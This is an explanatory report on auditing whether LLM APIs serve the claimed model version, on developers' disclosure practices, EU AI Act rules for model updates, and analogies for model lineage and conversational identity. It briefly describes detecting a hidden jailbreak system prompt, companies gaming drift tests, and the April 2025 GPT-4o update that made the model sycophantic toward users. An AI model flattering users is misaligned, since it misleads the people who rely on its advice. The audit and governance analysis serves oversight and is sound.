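Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past. If a provider always sends 80 percent of requests to one model and 20 percent to another, the pattern of answers stays the same from month to month and neither method detects the mixture. OpenAI's clean record therefore does not rule out a steady mixture, or one that changes too slowly for a day-to-day comparison to detect.

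Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe such an endpoint with a formula. Let P be the distribution of answers from the model that the customer asked for, Q the distribution from another model, and q the share of requests that the other model answers. The customer then sees

(1 − q) × P + q × Q

Suppose the first model answers "7" to a request for a random number 60 percent of the time, and the second does so 20 percent of the time. If the second model handles a quarter of requests (q = 0.25), the endpoint answers "7" in 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent of cases. That is 10 points below the first model's rate, a quarter of the 40-point gap between the two models. This difference is proportional to q. Halving the chance variation takes four times as many answers, so detecting a share half as large does too.

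For these invented models, the numbers below give an 80 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, if the tester already knows P exactly:

| Share answered by the second model | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 |
| 16% | About 460 |
| 10% | About 1,200 |
| 0.8% | About 180,000 |

The 16 percent row matches the peak share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025, and the 0.8 percent row matches the initial share. Even if the wrong servers had given answers this different, an outsider would have had little chance of noticing the fault in its first weeks.

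The rank-based test compares an API with a copy of the model that the tester runs locally. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. The tester then scores every answer by how high its tokens typically rank among the local copy's predictions. If the API runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores, so its positions across many prompts should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the two models probably differ.

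Zhu and colleagues repeated this for values of q from 0 to 1 and measured how often the test detected the second model. The table gives the average over all these shares:

| Second model | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 86–90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rounded to 4 bits | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, rounded to 4 bits | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rounded to 4 bits | 39% |
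| Llama 3.2 3B, rounded to 8 bits | 13% |
| Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, rounded to 8 bits | 5% |

If a test never detected a change below some value of q and always detected it above that value, an average of 64 percent would put the threshold at 0.36, and an average of 90 percent would put it at 0.10. The real curves rise more gradually, but the comparison shows that a strange system prompt is detectable at a much smaller share than a rounded model. The 5 percent in the last row is no better than the test's false-alarm rate, so a provider could round Mistral or Gemma to 8 bits for every customer without this test detecting it.

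The test usually detected a difference between a local copy of Llama 3.2 3B and the same model hosted by Nebius and Novita. It rarely detected one between two local copies on different processors, so ordinary hardware variation probably does not explain the result. A rival test that compares text letter by letter also reported a large difference for Mistral at Hugging Face, but most of that difference disappeared when Zhu and colleagues restored a space missing from the start of each answer.

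The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid this by using the developer's own API as the reference. Their method is meant for checking relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It prompts a model to choose from short lists of items such as numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which items they tend to pick. They tested it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit of 250 requests nearly always distinguished one model from another, even within the same family, and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

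The method can also estimate q without specifying the second model in advance, as long as that model is among the candidates. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error was about 0.06 with 50 answers to each of five questions, and 0.03 with 200 answers to each. That is accurate enough to estimate an effective number of versions. If the true split is 50–50 and the estimate is 47–53, the effective number would be 1.99 instead of 2. Outsiders could therefore calculate this number, which companies don't publish, but only if the share stays constant and each model is also available separately as a reference. Miao and colleagues have not yet tried this on a live service that mixes models.

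Their method also cannot distinguish a change of configuration from a change of model. When they kept GPT-6 Sol but gave it a persona, a long irrelevant text or an instruction to prefer certain options, the test rejected it every time. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a small change of temperature often led to rejection. A customer who sees a rejection knows that the service behaves differently from the reference, but not whether the model has changed.

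### GPT-6 Astra without log probabilities or temperature

The cheapest methods don't work on GPT-6 Astra. At the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI said that it doesn't support log probabilities or custom temperature values. Without log probabilities, nobody outside OpenAI can track the probability of the first token after "x". Testers also can't lower the temperature to amplify small shifts on border inputs, where two tokens are tied.

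Customers also can't turn off the model's reasoning, so GPT-6 Astra may write many hidden tokens before the first visible one. This makes a one-word answer more expensive and adds another source of chance variation. Chauvin and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon's Bedrock, where they had to leave out two endpoints because hidden reasoning kept them from seeing the first token.

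Tests that compare many complete answers remain possible. Miao and colleagues did not include GPT-6 Astra, but their audit of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, cost about 3.5 cents. Repeating it daily would cost about $13 a year, and repeating it hourly about $307, compared with 14 cents for hourly log-probability tracking of GPT-4.1. A company or research group could afford daily checks, but these would probably miss a fault that lasted a few hours and might miss the small changes that log probabilities reveal.

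The tester also needs a baseline. OpenAI offers no older dated version of GPT-6 Astra, so anyone checking in December whether the model still behaves as it did at release needs answers saved in September.

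## Which version was tested: company documents and EU law

Developers publish their own test results when they release a model. Outsiders could use those results as a baseline if they knew that developers had tested the version that customers use, but for most models they cannot be sure.

### GPT-5's labels and its API name

In its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported safety scores mainly for two models, labelled gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers instead call gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that connects this name to the tested models. They conclude that an auditor cannot tell which dated snapshot produced the scores.

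A reader can still partly work out which scores apply to the snapshot. OpenAI wrote in the card that its API gives direct access to the thinking model, so the scores for gpt-5-thinking apply. The scores for gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presented as the successor to GPT-4o, are for a different model. The snapshot's name contains GPT-5's release date, so the snapshot is probably the model OpenAI tested or a very close relative.

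The reader cannot infer that OpenAI tested exactly that checkpoint, or that it used the same system prompt and filters as the public API. A card from August 2025 can't show how the service behaved a year later. ChatGPT users know even less, because GPT-5's router chose which model answered them.

Rerunning the tests gives only weak evidence of which version was tested. Suppose a card reports that 99 percent of a model's answers were safe, and an outsider who sends 500 similar prompts gets 493 safe answers, or 98.6 percent. That result is consistent with the card, but a different version that gave unsafe answers twice as often would do at least this well about one time in five.

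### What the scorecard counted

To find out how common this problem is, Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, on subjects such as version names, retirement notices and safety tests, and four separate questions for hosts.

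One person did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not repeat the scoring, so nobody knows how often two scorers would have agreed. When every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

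| Finding | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| Developer publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Developer compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documentation describes a snapshot name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Public list shows which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety report names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| Outsiders can verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
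| Usage policy applies to a particular model version | 0 |

Anthropic partly succeeded in identifying which version it tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the figures may not describe the model that customers get.

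The zero for verification depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. In the published question list, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether public information is enough to match the served model to a safety evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 arguably meets that standard. But in their analysis, they require a way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API are the ones the company tested. No developer offers that, and any company would find it hard to do so without letting someone inspect its servers.

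Developers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average. OpenAI had the most points, 23, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because two questions did not apply to it, as it has no consumer chatbot. Meta came last with 8, though its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the scorer could check. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still test its models carefully.

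### Terms that restrict benchmarking

A provider's terms of service may restrict outsiders who want to check for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in some way, while Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 do not. Cohere's terms are the most direct, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, one of the hosts, has a similar ban.

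The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. It is doubtful whether these clauses cover a university group that publishes test results, so "six of nine" combines one clear ban with five possible ones. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent researcher. A vague clause can still discourage people who can't afford a lawyer.

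Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and people working on governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. Notifying the provider after the test would be better, since a provider that knew in advance could prepare for it.

### Replicate's content hashes

A host can tie a model's name to exact files, as Replicate does with content hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters, and changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different hash. Making a second file with the same hash is impractical by design, so a researcher who publishes the hash with test results identifies exactly which files were tested. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a company could also publish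 one for a model whose weights are secret.

A hash of the weights alone does not cover most of the serving configuration, including the system prompt, filters, router and hardware. When Anthropic's servers put Thai words into English answers in 2025, the checkpoint file had not changed, so its hash would have stayed the same. The hash would also stay the same if the server loaded the original file and then rounded the weights. Nor does a hash show how large a change is, because a harmless edit and a complete retraining both produce a new one.

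Anyone who downloads an open model can calculate its hash, but customers of a closed model never have the file. If the API returned a hash, they would have to trust that the provider was running the file it came from. Publishing a hash would still be useful, because the company would be making a specific claim that an inspector could check.

In the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with EU law, the documentation form has an entry for such evidence, called "model authenticity". A company that distributes model files can enter a secure hash, while one that offers a service can enter its web address, which identifies the service but not the weights behind it. The entry is meant only for authorities, so businesses that build products on the model do not receive it.

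### One model from pre-training onwards

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for this work, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

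The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as one model under these rules. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

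This way of counting gives far fewer models than customers see. The eleven published descendants of the smaller Olmo 3 base would count as one model. So would every GPT-4o version from May 2024 to April 2025, if OpenAI built them all from one pre-training run. In that case, the April rollback would have replaced one version of the model with another. GPT-5.1 counts as a different model from GPT-5 only if OpenAI pre-trained it afresh, which customers cannot tell from the version number.

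By contrast, another firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

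Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented assistant, used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A third of that is 10²⁵.

| Who trains Larch further | Extra calculations | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Its own maker | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Still the same model |
| Another firm | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The firm probably becomes the provider of a modified model |
| Another firm | 10²³ | Larch's maker probably remains the only provider |

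The cases in the first two rows could produce identical weights, but only the first would leave the number of models unchanged. This distinction makes sense as a way to assign duties, though it makes little sense as a description of the technology. Larch's maker already has to document the model and manage its risks, while the other firm would have no such duties unless the law treated it as a provider.

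A firm that doesn't know how much computation went into the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear which of them has modified it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which for most closed models would be the original developer. It expects that few modifications currently pass the threshold.

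Further training by the original provider can still change that provider's duties. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its total training computation exceeds 10²⁵ calculations. A provider that used 9 × 10²⁴ in pre-training and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ passes that threshold. It then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model is legally the same one.

### What providers report after an update

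A company that treats many versions as one model must still document them. The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle, with some exceptions for open-source models. Companies that follow the code of practice list the public versions that the documentation covers, update the documentation when they release new versions, and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. They give part of the documentation to businesses that build on the model, and the AI Office can ask for more.

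Models with systemic risk have stricter rules, set out in the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Before release, a company that has signed the chapter sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report describes the versions on offer, explains how their safeguards and risks differ, includes the system prompt and argues that the risks are acceptable. After release:

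1. The company updates the report if it has reason to think that a change has seriously weakened that argument. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation for each answer, if they materially change what the model can or tends to do.
2. If the company is making such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change.
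3. The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days of its approval inside the company. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report.
4. For its most capable models, the company sends an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. The AI Office may therefore be able to tell which version was tested when customers cannot. The public gets a summary at most, and companies can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

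Abraham and Bucknall write that current rules mainly concern the model's weights and pay less attention to the system around them. The safety chapter, however, counts a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version. The duty to update the report still depends on words such as "materially", and the company is the first to judge whether they apply. A company that believed a new system prompt was harmless would have no reason to report it before the next regular update.

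The safety chapter also contains a limited safe harbour. Companies give selected independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing private data. Normally a company can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The safe harbour does not protect other researchers.

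### Three triggers and two real updates

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- Capability: the model's results on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, it refuses noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or it gains a new dangerous ability. The company then has to repeat the full evaluation.
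- Drift: the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further from their earlier pattern than a fixed limit. The company then has to update its documentation.
- Component: the company changes the system prompt, a classifier, the router, the tools or another part of the serving configuration. The company then has to record and disclose the change within a fixed time.

They leave the exact limits to regulators, so any test of the proposal involves some guesswork. Here is how it might have applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which changed the weights, and to the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026:

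| Trigger | GPT-4o update | Claude Code word limits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably not | Probably not |
| Drift | Probably, with suitable prompts | Yes, if the tests ran in Claude Code |
| Component | Not for the new weights | Yes |

The GPT-4o result shows a weakness in the proposal. The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests, and flattery is neither a refusal nor a dangerous ability in the usual sense, so the capability trigger would probably have missed it. The drift trigger would have worked if the prompts had included people asking for opinions on their plans, but not if they had all been mathematics questions. Even then, OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation, not run a new safety evaluation, although the problem was serious enough for the company to withdraw the update within days. Adding tests for sycophancy and similar tendencies to the capability trigger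 would fix this case, though regulators would have to know which tendencies to test for.

The EU's safety chapter might have done better here, because it includes changes in a model's "propensities", or tendencies, and mentions public mental health among the risks to consider. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, however, so it might not have thought a new report necessary. (The EU rules did not yet apply in April 2025.)

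The component trigger works well for Claude Code. Anthropic would have had to disclose the new line even though its first tests had found no harm in it, and users who noticed worse answers would have had a likely cause to check. But Anthropic removed the line after four days, so with a two-week disclosure deadline, users could have learned of it only after it was gone. Drift tests run only through the API would have missed the change because the line was not used there.

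### Cost, gaming and security

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the workload. Repeating a full evaluation for every edit to a busy service's configuration would be impossible. Logging the edits would take much less time. At ten minutes each, 300 entries would take 50 hours a year, which a large company can easily manage. Drift tests would also cause some false alarms. With weekly tests and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a company would update each model's documentation needlessly two or three times a year. The burden would be heavier for small firms, and important edits could be hard to find in a log full of trivial ones. Companies could reduce that problem by marking the edits they expect users to notice.

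A company could also game fixed tests by training its model to give steady results on the official prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, but admit that neither would solve the problem completely. A company could also split one large change into several small ones. If the limit is five points and each update lowers a score by four, the score can fall by 16 points in four updates without any single update exceeding the limit. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, instead of with the version just before it.

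Security is the best reason for keeping some details secret. Knowing exactly what a classifier blocks would help someone get past it, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding some of Fable 5's limits. That is a reason to withhold the classifier's rules, but a much weaker reason to hide that the classifier changed on a certain day. The EU code already makes a similar division, giving the AI Office the full report and the public a shortened one.

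A company could also publish a hash of its system prompt and filter settings with each set of test results, and a new hash whenever it changed them. Outsiders could then tell that the configuration was no longer the tested one without learning what was in it. The company would have to add a long random string before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an attacker could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes matched.

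## Descent, overlap and mixing among model versions

The European Commission's guidelines treat all the versions that a company develops from one pre-training run as the same model. That helps decide who has to document them, but not how the versions are related. People who say that model generations blur together may mean any of three things:

- Coexistence: old and new versions are available at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o both answer API requests until January 2027.
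- Mixing of service: one name or one conversation draws on several versions, as when ChatGPT's router sent some messages in a GPT-4o chat to GPT-5 Instant.
- Blending of inheritance: traits of one version pass into another, for example because a company trains a new model on an older one's answers.

Descent, overlap and mixing can each happen without the other two. Suppose the maker of Larch, the invented assistant, trains its June version partly on the March version's answers, then switches every server to the June version at midnight. The June version inherits traits from the March version, although the two are never in service together. A chat that begins that evening and ends the next morning contains replies from both, again without overlap. OpenAI's retirement dates are good evidence that its versions coexist, but not of what one version inherited from another.

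### A family tree of checkpoints

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives exact definitions for a family tree of models. The root is a pre-trained model that nobody has fine-tuned. Every other model has exactly one parent, the model whose weights its own training started from. Models with the same parent are siblings. Here is a tree for Larch, with an extra version made in April:

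```
Larch base model
├── March version
│   └── April version   (training started from the March weights)
└── June version        (training started again from the base)
        ^ learned partly from answers the March version wrote
```

The April version is a child of the March version, and the June version is a sibling of the March version. The difference matters when a version has a fault. If post-training made the March version flatter its users, the April version starts with that tendency in its weights, and further training has to remove it. The June version starts without it, but could acquire it if the company uses the same reward signals or includes the March version's flattering answers in the training data. Two flattering versions in a row therefore don't prove that one descends from the other. Sam Altman's remark that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic is consistent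 with either relationship.

Some models have more than one parent. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses models' relatives to predict their performance, distinguishes models fine-tuned from a single parent from those merged from several by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.4 in the other, an equal merge gives the new model 0.3. The larger Olmo 3 model came from a merge of two parallel training runs, so its family chart is a network rather than a tree. Unlike an animal, which inherits genes whole, a merged model gets the average of its parents' weights, although its behaviour need not be halfway between theirs.

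Training a model on another model's answers passes on traits but not weights. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), a philosopher's account of evolution, describes biological cases of "formal reproduction", in which a parent determines the form of its offspring but supplies none of its matter. A retrovirus such as HIV makes a cell build new virus particles from the cell's own materials. A prion, a misfolded protein, makes existing proteins of the same kind misfold too.

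A model trained on another's answers seems closer to the prion case. It already has its own weights from pre-training, and it picks up some of the other model's habits. Godfrey-Smith doubts that prions really reproduce, since they reshape something that already exists, and there is similar reason to hesitate to call the older model a parent. The influence can still be strong. If a rival company trains its model on Claude's answers, that model inherits from Claude even though the two share no ancestor.

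### What is known about descent

Outsiders can draw a model's full family tree only when its developer publishes the intermediate models. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that no models are missing, which is false for companies that keep most of their checkpoints private.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's post-training suggests that the company trained each update from a base model rather than from the previous update. But it did not say whether it used the same base every time or ever made an exception. It also did not name the existing models that wrote some of the ideal answers used in training.

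| Versions | Relation | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Olmo 3 base and its eleven published descendants | Ancestor and descendants | Documented, with the checkpoints |
| Larger Olmo 3 model and the two runs behind it | Child and two parents | Documented |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Same underlying model, different safeguards | Stated by Anthropic |
| March and April 2025 versions of GPT-4o | Probably siblings | Inferred from OpenAI's general description |
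| GPT-4o and the models whose answers it learned from | Learner and sources | Practice stated, models not named |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Unknown | Version numbers do not show whether they share a base |

Researchers have tried to fill such gaps by comparing the text that models generate. *PhyloLM* (2024) applies methods from biology for reconstructing evolutionary trees to 111 open models and 14 of OpenAI's older ones, among others. One test used only the five latest models from a group of Mistral models with a known history. The method recovered the right branches, but with one set of prompts it put the root in the wrong place. It also found that GPT-3, OPT and some Falcon models had more in common with each other than other families did, although three organisations trained them. Similar training data could explain this, so similarity can suggest shared descent but doesn't prove it.

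*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and finds that members of a family tend to resemble one another. It also finds steady drifts from parent to child towards more permissive licences, English-only use and shorter documentation. Developers choose a model's licence, which isn't stored in the weights, so some of the family resemblance comes from the habits of the people doing the fine-tuning.

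### The case for discrete generations

The best argument for discrete generations is that every version has a definite starting point and the company copies it exactly. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI loaded one checkpoint, HH, onto all the servers that needed it.

Biologists look for a similar narrowing when they can't tell reproduction from growth. In *Individuals* (2018), Godfrey-Smith gives the example of quaking aspens, which send up new trunks from a shared root system. Hundreds of trunks could be hundreds of trees or one very large one. If a life cycle passes through a single cell, a stage he calls a bottleneck, growth has to begin again, and the result is a new individual even if it has the same genes as its parent. HH's sycophancy reached everyone who used the default model, much as a mutation in that first cell reaches the whole body.

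Running versions side by side also doesn't mix their weights. During the April rollout, some servers held the March version and others held HH, but no model halfway between them existed. Unlike animal populations, which can interbreed when they meet, two checkpoints combine only if someone merges them or trains one on the other's answers. The result is a new checkpoint with its own starting point.

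OpenAI seems to have started every GPT-4o update from the base model, which would separate the generations further. If so, the base model was like a mammal's germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm and are the only cells that can give rise to offspring. The versions in ChatGPT were like the rest of the body's cells. They would have passed on no weights, however popular they became, though their answers and users' reactions to them could still have influenced later versions.

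Godfrey-Smith developed these criteria for organisms and colonies, whose parts can reproduce on their own. He doubts that they help with genes and viruses, which need outside machinery to copy them. A checkpoint is more like a virus in this respect. He also counts exact duplicates as separate individuals, so a thousand servers running HH would hold a thousand individuals of one type. The argument for discrete generations is about types, so it shows clearly when HH began, but not how many copies were running or for how long.

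### The case for a mixed population

Users always deal with a service that combines a checkpoint with a serving configuration, and companies change these parts at different times. The advice users get, good or bad, comes from the whole service, as did the Thai words that some users found in Claude's English answers.

Some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The trees and ants reproduce separately, so the pair forms again only when new ants settle in a new tree. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the term "interactor" may suit such recurring combinations, and that a human and their gut bacteria may be another example. A deployed model also combines parts with separate histories. After the April 2025 rollback, for example, the March checkpoint may have run under a system prompt that OpenAI had written for HH.

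The grape Pinot meunier shows how different those histories can be. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for centuries, and one of its cell layers has a mutation that the others lack. A cell from that layer of a vine in France is more closely related to a cell from the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to cells in the next layer of its own vine. Similarly, a GPT-5 snapshot on Microsoft's Azure is most closely related to models on OpenAI's own servers, while the content filter deployed with it has a different origin.

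If we treat the whole service as the unit of descent, clean generations are rare because its parts seldom all change at once. An update to the service may be more like metamorphosis than birth, since one larva can become only one adult, even though metamorphosis kills most of the body's cells in many animals. ChatGPT likewise remained one product while its default model changed from the March version to HH and back. Checkpoints are different because one base can have many descendants.

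But versions remain distinct when they are mixed, just as each plant in a field sown with two kinds of wheat is still one kind or the other. The ten-turn conversation described earlier was mixed in this sense, because every reply came from either GPT-4o or GPT-5 Instant. The idea of a mixed population is therefore a good description of what users receive, but a weak claim about the versions themselves.

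### Restored models and dormant seeds

A rollback disturbs the order of generations by replacing a newer version with an older one. Seeds can disturb it in a similar way by sprouting years after their parent plants have died. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2021) describes a seed bank as a reservoir of inactive individuals. The term also covers dormant bacteria and animals. Darwin saw more than 500 plants sprout from three tablespoons of pond mud.

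In the basic model of dormancy, individuals move between an active pool and a dormant one. The two pools can differ greatly. In one alpine grassland, only 20 percent of the species occurred both as plants above ground and as seeds below. Because dormant individuals can return, the population has a kind of memory, and types missing from the active pool are not necessarily extinct.

The March version of GPT-4o fits this description, since it left ordinary use in ChatGPT for a few days and then returned. Lennon and colleagues also point out that old genotypes do not always suit new conditions, and a restored model can have the same problem. After the rollback, the March version had to continue conversations that HH had partly written.

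GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT in August 2025 resembles dormancy less closely, because developers could still call versions of it through the API while most ChatGPT users could not select it. The model was more like a species that dies out in one pond, survives in another and then recolonises the first. *Evolution with a seed bank* compares moving in and out of dormancy to migration between subpopulations. Both can preserve diversity that the active population would otherwise lose.

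The comparison is weaker on how the old type survives. A stored checkpoint can stay exactly the same for as long as someone keeps an undamaged copy, but seeds age, and predators, disease and burial destroy many of them. Lennon and colleagues cite a desert annual in which fewer than 10 percent of seeds last beyond five years. Dormant cells also accumulate mutations, although probably more slowly than dividing ones.

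A rollback also brings back the old type much faster than a seed does. One seed grows into one plant, which then has to compete and reproduce. OpenAI could load one file onto as many servers as it liked, so the April rollback took about a day. The file was still in storage afterwards.

A checkpoint returns only when a company chooses to bring it back, whereas wild seeds sprout without anyone's decision. Some seeds respond to cues such as temperature or rainfall. Others wait even in good conditions, and this variation spreads the risk of a bad year. The experiment in *Bacteria-phage coevolution with a seed bank* is a closer parallel to bringing back a checkpoint. The researchers kept dormant bacteria outside the living population, so they could control the size and age of the seed bank and how much of it they mixed back in.

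Even in that experiment, bacteria that return can reproduce and pass on their genes. The March version rejoined the models in service, but it could contribute to later models only if OpenAI trained one from its weights or on its answers.

### What a user is talking to when the model changes

If a model changes partway through a conversation, even a complete family tree of its versions would not settle whether the user is still talking to the same thing. Philosophers have proposed several answers, often without assuming that language models have minds like ours.

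Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain his reasoning. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because one conversation can move between data centres and one processor can handle many conversations.

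A better candidate for the user's conversation partner is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But a virtual instance belongs to one model, so it ends when the conversation switches to another. Chalmers therefore groups the successive instances in a conversation into a single thread and identifies the user's partner with that thread.

Beckmann and Butlin think he should have stopped at the virtual instance. As a model processes a conversation, it builds internal results that contain much more information than the words themselves. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicting the next token after 101 tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier positions. Some of these results work like plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit"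 became active before Claude wrote the line's first word.

If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably hosts successive minds, if it hosts any. Moving the same model to another server is different, because the new server can recompute almost the same internal results from the text.

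But their example may exaggerate what a user loses. ChatGPT's router chose a model for each message, so the earlier model had finished its reply before any switch. The new model would still form its own view of the topic and the user, but it would rarely have to complete a reply that another model had started.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the user's partner is a character that arises between the user and the model, rather than the model itself. They compare this to the way two people playing Dungeons & Dragons keep up their characters together. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting companion an illusion because each step of a conversation is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre. Keeling and Street reply that the character can persist even if several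 models help to produce it. On one theory of mind, they consider the character real if treating it as having beliefs and desires is the most efficient way to predict the conversation.

That test also gives a reason to doubt that some characters survive a model switch. If a companion's replies become hard to predict afterward, the old character no longer explains them well. The user who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o seems to have experienced this.

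In the ten-turn conversation, GPT-5 Instant took over from GPT-4o at turn 4, and GPT-4o returned at turn 7. The accounts have these consequences:

| What the user talks to | At turn 4 | At turn 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A different partner | The original partner again |
| The hardware running it | A different partner, as after any move to another server | The original only if the same hardware resumes |
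| The virtual instance | A different partner | The original resumes, or a third begins |
| The thread | The same partner | The same partner |
| The character | The same, if the character carries over | The same, on the same condition |
| No lasting partner (Birch) | Nothing persists | Nothing persists |

The virtual instance can be counted in two ways at turn 7, because GPT-4o can rebuild its internal results for the first three turns, but the conversation continued without it after that. Beckmann and Butlin allow a similar choice when a conversation moves between servers, which can be counted as either one interrupted instance or a new instance on each server.

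They also take seriously the idea of counting by persona, a stable set of values and traits that a model adopts. On one version, the same persona on the same weights is one entity across all its conversations. The April rollback would then have brought back a single partner shared by millions of people, whereas on Chalmers's account each of them kept the separate partner they already had. Counting by persona would also mean that a partner could disappear without any change of weights, if a user's prompt pushed the model into a different persona.

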